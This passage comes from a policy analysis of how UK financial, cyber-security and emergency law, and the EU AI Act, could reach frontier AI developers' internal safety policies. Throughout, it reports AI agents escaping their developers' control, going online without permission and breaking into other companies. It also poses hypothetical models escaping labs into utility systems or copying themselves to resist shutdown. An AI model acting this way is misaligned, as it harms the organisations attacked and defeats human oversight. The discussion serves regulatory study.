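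The planned regulations could change this. The wording on using AI services to commit priority offences is broad enough that ministers might require developers to assess whether their chatbots could help a terrorist with a weapon. Ofcom could then examine some of the same evidence that a safety framework relies on. But the proposals in the December consultation concentrate on illegal content. The priority offences that Parliament approved in 2023 also don't include computer hacking, and the new power concerns harm from AI services, so it would be difficult to apply to an agent that breaks out of a laboratory before its developer has released it.

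## Banks and insurers: a working power to review internal policies

UK financial regulators have all four powers over the firms they supervise. They can read a bank's internal policy on AI, judge it, order a change and punish the bank for ignoring the order. Unlike the ICO and Ofcom, they don't first have to find a connection with personal data or illegal content. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, mainly to check that they are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how those firms and thousands of others treat customers and behave in markets.

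### Powers that come with a licence

The powers come from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which makes it a crime to run a bank or an insurer in the UK without permission from the regulators. A firm that gets permission also accepts continuing supervision.

Section 165 lets either regulator demand information and documents that it reasonably needs for its work. Supervisors can usually just ask, because their rules already require firms to be open and co-operative. If a bank declined to hand over a risk assessment because it was a "live document", as Snap did in 2023, it could be breaking those rules even without a formal notice.

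Under section 166, a regulator can order a skilled person report on any matter about which it could demand documents. *How to survive a section 166 review* (Hamblin, 2016) says the regulator sometimes lets the firm choose the expert, subject to approval. This may be a weakness, since the expert may hope for more work from the firm, but the regulator decides what the report must cover and can appoint the expert itself.

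The FCA can require a change under section 55L, and the PRA can do so under section 55M. Either regulator can order a firm to do something or stop doing it if the firm is failing, or seems likely to fail, to meet the conditions of its permission. Either can also make an order to advance its objectives, such as protecting consumers or keeping banks sound, so it need not prove that the firm has broken a rule. An urgent order can take effect at once, and the firm can challenge it in the Upper Tribunal.

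Individual managers are responsible too. The regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but it must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The PRA has used this power in a case involving a supplier's technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts for days or weeks. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier that built and ran the system. Abarca had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them enough.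 The penalty came five years after the failure, a long delay given how quickly AI changes.

### What a bank's policy on models must contain

Banks have used mathematical models for decades to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, sets out how the PRA expects banks to manage the risks of using these models. It took effect in May 2024.

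A bank must keep a full list of its models and rate each one by how complex it is and how much damage it could do. The board must approve the overall policy, and a named senior manager must be responsible for it. The policy must set standards for the data that go into a model and for how staff build, test and use it. People who did not build the model must check it independently. The policy must set out what happens when a model proves weak, including who can restrict its use and who can grant an exception.

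A bank that buys a model from a supplier still has these responsibilities. It should satisfy itself that the supplier has tested the model to the bank's own standards, and then monitor how well the model performs on the bank's customers.

SS1/23 applies to AI. It covers all types of model, including those based on machine learning, according to slides the PRA (2025) used at meetings with banks. *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, an article on the website of the trade body UK Finance, reports that Bank of England officials confirmed that SS1/23 was not limited to the models banks use to calculate capital. A chatbot that recommends which loans to approve would be hard to leave off a bank's list of models.

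But SS1/23 only applies to banks and investment firms that have permission to calculate some of their capital requirements with their own models, so it doesn't cover insurers or many smaller banks. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, said in March that insurers had no equivalent and that the PRA was instead raising similar concerns in its letter on supervision. The PRA can still demand an insurer's AI policy and order changes to it, but it has a less detailed published standard to judge the policy against.

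The principles are expectations rather than binding rules. If a bank falls well short of them, the PRA can rely on its rule that firms must have effective systems for managing risk. The PRA expects banks to assess themselves against the principles every year. Supervisors can ask for the results, pick a few models from the bank's list and check whether staff followed the policy.

### A lending model, from request to order

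Suppose a large bank pays a Californian developer to use its general-purpose model. The model reads loan applicants' bank statements and recommends whether to lend, and staff nearly always follow its recommendations. The bank's policy is that an independent team retests each important model once a year, but the developer replaces its model every two months.

A PRA supervisor asks for the policy, the list of models and the last test report. The report covers a version that the developer withdrew eight months ago. The bank has not broken its policy, because the annual test is not due until the spring, but the supervisor can still object. Under SS1/23, a bank should test significant changes to a model, and testing one version in six is unlikely to be enough.

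The regulators then order a skilled person report. The expert runs several thousand old applications through both the version the bank tested and the one it now uses. The current version turns down far more self-employed people who went on to repay their loans. The FCA is concerned about unfair treatment, while the PRA is concerned that the bank did not know its lending had changed.

The regulators would probably then invite the bank to request a restriction itself, which the Act allows and would avoid a contested order. If the bank refused, they could use sections 55L and 55M to make it stop using the model's recommendations until the independent team had tested the current version. They could also require the bank to change its policy so that no new version handled an application before passing the same tests. A bank that disobeyed would face a fine with no legal maximum and could eventually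 lose its permission to operate. The manager responsible for models would have to explain why nobody had noticed the problem.

Neither regulator appears to have publicly imposed an order like this over AI. But most supervision happens in private, so banks may well have changed their AI policies after a meeting with a regulator without the public knowing.

### Where the power stops

The expert in this example can show that the new version behaves differently, but can't show why. Only the developer knows how it trained the model and what it tested before the release. The regulators' power to demand documents covers a bank, its staff and its corporate group, but generally not an independent supplier.

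The regulators can partly get round this in two ways. If the bank is outsourcing an important function, its contract should give the bank and its regulators access to relevant information. Section 166 also requires anyone who provides services to the bank on the matter under review to give the skilled person reasonable help, and a court can enforce this. The skilled person could therefore ask the developer about the lending model. It would be much harder to argue that a report on one bank's loans required the developer to hand over its rules on containment or internal use, and even harder to enforce such a demand in California.

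Banks often know little about the AI they buy. The Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that financial firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, against 77% for systems developed in-house, and that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts for suppliers' systems. A supervisor could obtain every document such a bank holds and still learn little about how a supplier's model works.

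An order also binds only the bank. If twenty banks used the same faulty model, the regulators would have to deal with each bank separately, and none of the orders would require the developer to fix the model.

### Extending the power to suppliers

Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023 to give financial regulators direct powers over suppliers that many firms depend on. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation. Under section 312L of the Act, it can designate a company only if a failure or disruption in the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The government's cyber security bill would create a similar scheme for suppliers to other essential services.

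Once the Treasury designates a company, the Bank, PRA and FCA oversee it jointly. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, from Compare the Cloud, lists the main duties. The company must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report incidents in stages to the regulators and the affected firms, and assess its own compliance. The regulators can order a skilled person report on the company, as they can for a bank. They can also direct it to do something or to stop doing something.

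*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a January report by the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, recommended that ministers use this regime to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank rejected that description in its April reply, which Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises. The Bank pointed to SS1/23 and said it planned to build on the principles in it that year.

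The Treasury first designated parts of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. The committee welcomed the July decision but said that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). Ministers have therefore met the recommendation on cloud providers, but it is unclear whether they have met it on AI.

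Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell banks access to AI models through their cloud businesses. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, says oversight covers a company's systemic services to the financial sector, not its wider operations. It does not say whether the AI models count as systemic services. Even if they do, Google's designated company is Google Cloud EMEA, which sells the models, not Google DeepMind, which develops and tests them.

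If the Treasury designated the developer with the three-day rule, the regulators could ask how it tests a new version before banks receive it, because a bad update could disrupt many banks at once. They could act on the rule on internal use only by showing that it endangered the service to banks, for example because engineers let the untested model run experiments on the machines that serve banks. A model that broke out of a separate research network and attacked another company would probably be outside their remit.

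A developer based abroad could still be designated, since two of the companies designated in November, BlackRock Financial Management and Bloomberg, are American. But the regulators cannot fine a critical third party. They can criticise it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or ban its services to UK financial firms. A ban would work through the banks, just as the court orders Ofcom can seek work through other businesses. It would take a widely used tool away from all those banks at once, so a developer might reasonably doubt that the regulators would ever impose one.

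### How much would work for AI developers?

The procedure in the lending example would suit a frontier developer quite well. A regulator could ask for the three-day rule, compare it with the test logs, hire an expert at the developer's expense and order a longer wait. It would need staff who understood the evidence, but it could pay for them as financial regulators already do, by charging the firms it supervises. Financial regulators are now consulting on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

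Banking's rules on personal responsibility might also work for AI companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer answers to the company, whereas a regulator would have approved the appointment of an equivalent officer at a bank and could fine them for careless decisions. For a foreign developer, the law would have to apply to whoever makes the decisions, because a manager in the London office would be easy to identify and fine but might have no say over a laboratory in San Francisco.

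Licensing is harder to copy. A bank needs permission to serve customers in Britain, so it rarely refuses a supervisor's request. An AI developer needs no such permission, and whether it should is disputed. Parliament has created strong powers over critical suppliers without requiring them to hold a licence, but the ultimate sanction under that regime depends on the suppliers' customers being regulated firms.

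Bank supervisors also have better evidence for judging a model than a regulator of AI developers would. They can compare a lending model's predictions with years of repayment records, and American regulators published detailed guidance on banks' models as early as 2011. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and a regulator can't wait for one before deciding whether a developer's threshold is too high. Even in banking, some older standards are already becoming hard to apply. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants said understanding a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. If supervisors make that change, they will need skills much closer to AISI's.

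The industry's location also matters because, unlike most frontier developers, the firms that SS1/23 covers are incorporated in the UK, and British authorities can reach their managers, money and records.

Even in finance, these powers have not always worked. When Northern Rock ran out of funding in 2007, the Financial Services Authority, which the PRA and FCA replaced in 2013, could demand documents, commission expert reports and restrict a bank's business. Its own review the following year found that it had assigned too few people to supervise the bank and had not pressed the managers hard enough about the weaknesses in their business model.

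## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: new powers over AI agents

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would update the UK's cyber security rules for essential services. In October 2026 the government added a clause that would let ministers make regulations for cases where a computer system may have been compromised because people lost oversight or control of an AI agent. Inspectors could then investigate what happened. This could let UK authorities examine some developers' internal policies after an incident. However, the bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and ministers have not yet written the regulations.

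### What the bill would change

The bill amends the NIS Regulations 2018, which already cover essential services and some digital providers. Narayan told MPs that these were the UK's only cross-sector cyber security regulations, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. The rules came from an EU directive. *Futureproofing* (2025), a UK government factsheet published with the bill, explains that ministers have needed a new Act of Parliament to make significant changes to them since the UK left the EU.

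The bill would extend the rules to data centres, to companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use, and to medium and large companies that run other organisations' IT. Companies that provide these services in the UK would have to comply even if they were based abroad, according to the law firm Travers Smith's briefing *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Regulators could also designate companies as critical suppliers if their failure could disrupt an essential service.

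Regulated companies would have to send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident beyond interruptions to a service. If a developer's escaped agents took passwords and private code from a British company, as happened to Hugging Face, the company would find it harder to justify not reporting it on the grounds that its platform had kept running. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that technology providers could have to tell their customers about significant incidents.

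The bill as introduced would raise the maximum fine for the most serious breaches from £17 million to 4% of worldwide turnover, if that is higher. This would be a large increase for a frontier developer, but it would apply only if the developer is a regulated person, meaning an organisation with duties under the NIS rules.

The government has deliberately kept the number of regulated persons small. "We regulate only where we must", a minister told Parliament, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief. The Lords' National Resilience Committee disagreed, and in November it urged ministers to bring more organisations under cyber security regulation and ensure that regulators had enough resources to enforce it. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) noted that the bill had been in development for more than five years.

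### The clause on AI agents

In a government statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. He promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services, and to set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. The government tabled its amendment to the bill on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

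The clause applies when a system may have been compromised, so the authorities could start investigating before they had proved that an agent had broken in. This is sensible because inspectors who had to establish the facts first would often arrive after the company had overwritten the logs. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

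The cause must also be a loss of oversight or control of an agent, which would probably exclude many attacks that use AI. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computer systems, and watches it obey, has lost neither. Even if the hospital suffered the same harm, the authorities would have to rely on the ordinary rules on cyber security and computer crime.

The test break-ins show that this line could be hard to draw. OpenAI's agents shared messages and got online without permission, so they clearly escaped its control. Anthropic's models attacked real companies while carrying out the hacking exercises they had been given, on machines that Anthropic wrongly believed were offline. Anthropic might argue that it had lost control of the network, not the agents. An inspector would reply that nobody was watching the logs, so Anthropic had at least lost oversight. The inspector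 would probably be right, which is a good reason for the clause to mention both control and oversight.

The clause leaves important definitions to the regulations, including what counts as an AI agent. A program that plans and carries out a week's work would clearly count, but a chatbot that can search the web and send an email if the user approves it is a harder case. A definition written into the Act in 2026 could be out of date by 2028, but leaving it out means Parliament would be granting a power without knowing how many products it covered.

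The regulations could give inspectors powers to enter premises, carry out tests and interview people. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust its pumps, and the agent changes settings it had no permission to change. Inspectors could visit the control room, interview the engineers about who gave the agent access, and rerun the agent on a copy of the system to see whether it did the same thing. They might also want the developer's own tests of the model. The company is unlikely to have those, just as banks often know little about the models they buy.

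Companies that failed to comply could face penalties. The government's *Futureproofing* factsheet, which predates the agent clause, says ministers could not use the bill's similar regulation-making powers to create criminal offences or to regulate anything other than network and information systems. If those limits also apply to the agent regulations, a company that refused to co-operate could be fined, but its managers could not be prosecuted under those regulations.

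Ministers would have to consult before making the regulations, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government plans to consult industry, and that the clause is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. That purpose goes beyond investigation, since preventing a recurrence usually means changing something.

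Smith (2026) complained in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial changes. The criticism is mostly fair, although MPs did consider the Lords' amendments a month later, on 24 November. The clause appeared after MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill, and a week is little time to examine a new power over a technology this important. A later vote on the regulations would only partly make up for this, because Parliament can approve or reject regulations of this kind but cannot amend them, and it very rarely rejects any.

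Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed removing a power that would let ministers change, by regulation, how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice issued under the bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) records that his amendment responded to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines such powers.

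### What is in force

None of the new powers is in force yet, so the 2018 rules still apply. The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, and it went to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. On 28 November, Business Quarter still described it as progressing through Parliament.

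The government planned for the bill's general regulation-making powers to take effect on the day of Royal Assent, the final step in making a bill law. Before anyone could use the bill to inspect an agent, ministers would still have to consult on the regulations, write them and get them through Parliament. This could well take as long as the planned regulations on AI chatbots, which ministers do not expect to put before Parliament until 2027 even though they already have the power to make them.

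### Does the clause cover AI developers?

Accounts of the clause's reach differ widely. Smith argues that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and make them test their models. The Register, a technology news site, reported that the clause does not automatically cover companies that make models. The government said in a factsheet published on 3 November that the clause is not a general framework for AI.

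As The Register explains, the bill protects the systems behind essential and digital services, and most of its duties fall on the organisations that run them. Making a general-purpose model is not a regulated activity, but a developer could come under the rules in several other ways, even if it is based in California.

Smith's argument depends on AI developers becoming critical suppliers. A developer could become one if an energy company or data centre used its model, but the bill as introduced sets several conditions. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated company, and must rely on network and information systems to do so. The regulator must also think that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the regulated company's service, with a significant impact on the economy or daily life in some part of the UK.

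The water company could meet these conditions if it bought access directly from the developer and the agent ran on the developer's computers. A failure of those computers in California might then stop the company's pumps in Yorkshire. The regulator would still have to ask how quickly the company's engineers could take over by hand. If they could do so within ten minutes, the developer would probably not be critical.

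The argument is weaker if the water company uses the same model through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud service. The cloud company is then the direct supplier, and it probably already has duties under the NIS rules. The developer supplies the water company only indirectly, so the bill's wording on direct supply makes the developer harder to designate.

Smith also suggests that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might be a critical supplier. This seems unlikely in most cases. If the water company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer may not know that the company uses it, and the developer's own systems could fail without affecting the company's pumps. A contractor that built the water company's agent from the model would be a much better candidate. The contractor might be a small firm, but in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience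 (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), another transcript, Narayan tells MPs that the critical supplier rules could cover smaller providers.

These conditions also poorly match the danger that the agent clause addresses. Regulators designate a supplier because an incident on its systems could interrupt a service, but a model can misbehave while its developer's systems are working perfectly. A developer whose agents acted dangerously would be a weak candidate for designation on these grounds if its servers never failed, even though inspectors might want to visit it more than any other developer.

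Developers could also come under the rules through their other businesses. A developer that ran its own large data centre in Britain would have duties as the operator, and one that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider. In August, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, used an amendment to ask whether the digital services covered by the rules included large language models and chatbots, according to a list published by UK Parliament. Lord Birt, another independent peer, tried to add providers of software and platforms, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Neither amendment would have been needed if the bill already clearly covered AI developers.

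Ministers could add a new activity, such as providing general-purpose AI models, to the NIS rules. They would need to show that the activity is essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society, consult those affected and win a vote in both Houses. Showing that it is essential could become easier as more companies depend on AI, but the government has not announced any plan to add such an activity.

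Smith is therefore right that the bill could apply to a foreign developer, but wrong to suggest that it would give the government power over AI companies in general. Inspectors could act only if a compromise was suspected, and only developers covered by the rules would have duties under them. The regulations could change this somewhat, because they will settle many of the details.

Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models, and cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The concern is reasonable for a country that depends on foreign models for its cyber defences. But the UK reached 7% without an AI Act, so we can infer little from that figure about how much delay a narrow power to investigate incidents would add.

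### Could a minister order a developer to rewrite a policy?

Suppose the developer with the three-day rule supplies the water company directly, and a regulator has designated it a critical supplier. On the fifth day of internal use, its new model gets out of the laboratory and into the computers that control the water company's pumps.

If the regulations were in force, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the three-day rule. They could interview the engineers who had applied it and find out what the tests had covered. They might run tests themselves or require the developer to. The developer could not refuse on the grounds that the rule was an unpublished internal document.

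It is less certain that anyone could then order a longer wait. If the government writes the regulations to prevent repeat incidents as well as investigate them, the regulations could allow an order to keep new models off any network connected to customers until the developer has tested whether the models can break out. This would change the policy in practice. A general order to test every model for thirty days would be harder to defend, because it would also cover models with no connection to an essential service. The developer could argue that separating its research network from its customers would solve the problem the law addresses.

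Regulators or inspectors would probably give the order, since they apply the regulations to particular companies, while ministers write them. This is a useful safeguard because a minister under pressure after an incident might want a quick and visible change even if the evidence supported a different one. It also means that a minister who thought three days was too short could not simply write to the developer and require ten.

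If the developer did not supply anyone in Britain, the inspectors could still examine the water company's systems. They might learn how the agent got in and what it did there, but not why the developer had let the model out of testing after three days. For that they would have to ask the developer, which could decline unless the regulations gave them powers over companies that are not otherwise regulated.

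The clause would not help if the model had stayed in the laboratory. A company could follow a reckless three-day rule for years without any system being compromised. The bill's general powers to set security requirements are more promising, because ministers could use them without waiting for an incident. For example, they could require every regulated company to test agents before giving them control of important equipment. But a rule like that would mainly change the internal AI policies of water companies and hospitals, and would reach a developer only if the developer was regulated.

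Some peers wanted to go further. UK Parliament's list of amendments shows that in September the Lords had before them a proposed clause that would have given AISI powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce its decisions. The clause would have come much closer to a power over internal policies, as would the wider regulator that MPs have called for. The clause does not appear to have become part of the bill.

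### Orders on grounds of national security

Another part of the bill, as introduced, would let ministers order a regulated person, such as a company, to take particular steps if a threat to its systems puts national security at risk. The steps must be necessary and proportionate. When the government published the bill, it said ministers could, for example, make a company monitor its systems more closely or isolate those at highest risk. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

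With this power, a minister could tell the water company to disconnect its agent immediately. If the developer was a designated critical supplier, the minister could perhaps also order it to keep a new model away from the systems that serve British customers. That order could temporarily override the three-day rule. It would need a real national security reason, and it would not be enough that the developer's policy was less careful than the minister would like.

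A direction to the water company would work even if the developer ignored the British government, because it would bind a company with managers and pumps in the UK. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that ministers were considering extending this approach to purchasing, with a ban on buying from risky vendors. Losing those customers might persuade a developer to change its policies, though the ban would not require it to.

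Parliament may not find out much about these directions. In February Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister, asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions that the government had redacted for security reasons, and Narayan answered "Yes." Two weeks later Spencer raised the matter again after receiving a letter about it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing an order to fix a weakness would help attackers find it. But if a minister used a direction to change a developer's policy, the public might never learn what the old policy was or why it was inadequate.

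### Emergency powers

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers a very broad power to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or, in the case of war or terrorism, the country's security. Threats to welfare include loss of life and disruption to supplies of water, energy or money. An AI agent that was shutting down hospitals or power stations could easily qualify, even if it was running on computers abroad.

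Emergency regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament can. In principle, they could order a British data centre to switch off its machines, or forbid a developer to use a model until it had changed its testing rules. But ministers must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough, and the regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and expire after 30 days at most, though the government can make new ones.

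No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. Ministers would therefore be using them for the first time during a fast-moving AI incident. The powers would also be of little use before an emergency was close. For example, an official who discovered the three-day rule in an ordinary week could not plausibly claim that it threatened the water supply.

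The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers it needed to intervene. The 2004 Act gives ministers some powers in a catastrophe, so the finding is more convincing for the period before one, when officials have worrying evidence but no emergency yet. The agent clause would fill part of this gap by allowing an investigation on suspicion, and national security directions would fill another part for regulated companies. Neither power would apply to a developer outside the NIS rules, so ministers would have to wait until the situation was bad enough for emergency regulations.

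### The "kill switch"

Some MPs and peers wanted a power designed for AI emergencies. A new clause before MPs in June 2026, NC12, would have allowed ministers to acquire "last-resort" powers over AI systems. The clause, which mentioned "superintelligent AI" by name, also required a report on the causes of AI emergencies. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists what the report would have to consider, including attacks by states, autonomous hacking and the development of systems that could escape human oversight.

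NC12 was apparently not added to the bill, since peers were asking for a similar power three months later. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that they wanted emergency powers, such as a "kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems. The bill was then in Grand Committee, where the Lords discuss amendments but do not vote on them. The government's own clause followed in October. It addresses some of the same worries about agents escaping control, but provides for investigation and regulation rather than a general power to switch systems off. As of early December, the kill switch does not appear to have been added to the bill.

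The phrase makes the power sound simpler than it would be. A minister could order a data centre in Slough to switch off a model running there. If the model was running in Texas, the minister could at most stop British organisations from using it or try to block its connections to the UK, neither of which would turn it off. An agent that had copied itself to several computers would be harder still to switch off, because officials would have to find the copies first. A widely used model might also be helping to run the hospitals and energy companies that the minister was trying to protect, so switching it off without warning could cause some of the damage the order was meant to prevent.

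A kill switch could still be worth having. If an agent is attacking British hospitals from a British data centre, nobody should have to spend a day working out which law allows them to stop it. But a kill switch would be a poor substitute for a power to revise internal policies, because the two would be used at different times and need different evidence. To stop a system, a minister mainly needs to know that it is dangerous now and that stopping it will do less harm than leaving it on. How long the developer tested it may not matter then.

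To revise the three-day rule, a regulator would need to know why three days was too short and what the developer should do instead. That takes longer, and it requires test records, experts and a standard to judge the policy against. The regulator would also have to consider future models, since the rule will apply to them too. If a minister shut down the escaped model but left the rule unchanged, engineers could start using its successor after three days of testing.

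A minister who had ordered a system to be shut down might refuse to let it back on until the developer changed its rules. This could be lawful if the change dealt with the danger that had justified the shutdown. It could also put strong pressure on a developer that earned a lot of money in the UK. But the minister would be negotiating over a policy during a crisis, possibly while hospitals waited for their systems to come back.

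## The EU, California and New York: how other laws reach internal policies

The European Union and California already regulate the internal policies of frontier developers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act lets officials judge a developer's safety measures inadequate and require better ones, although they do not appear to have done so yet. The two American laws mainly require a developer to publish a policy of its own choosing and follow it. All three laws cover companies whose models people use in Britain, so the UK may benefit from them without passing its own.

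### What developers hand over in Brussels

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations during training, which the leading models passed years ago.

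*Article 55*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these models to test them by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules), and keep the model and its computers secure. The article does not specify how long to test a model or how much risk is too much.

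Much of that detail is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Article 55 still applies to Meta, because a provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

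A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework explaining when it will evaluate a model during development, which levels of risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use and who is responsible for them. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework or any update. It also writes a model report for each model, giving the test results and explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives this report by the day of release, while the public gets a summary at most.

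Companies that sign the Code still set their own risk levels, but they must all cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to assess large-scale manipulation for the AI Office, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

### The Commission's powers

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission now has a version of each of the four powers.

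*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. That would include a company's unpublished rule on testing if the rule affected how the company met its duties under Article 55.

The Commission can assess a company by evaluating its model directly or by appointing independent experts to do so. *Article 92*, from the same European Commission text, lets the AI Office question the company about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures before asking for access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for these evaluations, lets the Commission demand model weights, source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. AISI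 has to negotiate for this kind of access and for limits on logging.

The European Commission has limited power to require a change. *Article 93*, in the Commission's text, lets it tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. This power does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To require safety measures, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw or recall the model, or accept a company's promises and make them binding.

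The Commission could obtain the developer's three-day rule fairly quickly but would need much longer to order a different one, because the AI Office would have to evaluate a model and connect the short testing period to a serious risk in the EU. The Commission might well negotiate a promise to test for longer sooner than that. Once it had made the promise binding, the developer could not quietly drop it, as it could drop a promise to AISI.

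Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures on initial evidence of a breach, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission may find it as hard as the ICO would to collect a fine in California, but the company would have its EU business to protect.

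All this requires people who can judge the evidence. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. The UK's AISI has a much larger team, so it is probably stronger, although the EU has the stronger law.

### What the EU has done with them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

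In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have used its legal powers to evaluate a model, require a safety measure or fine a developer.

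The Commission has been more forceful in public. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", which is true of its rules for general-purpose models but not of the whole Act.

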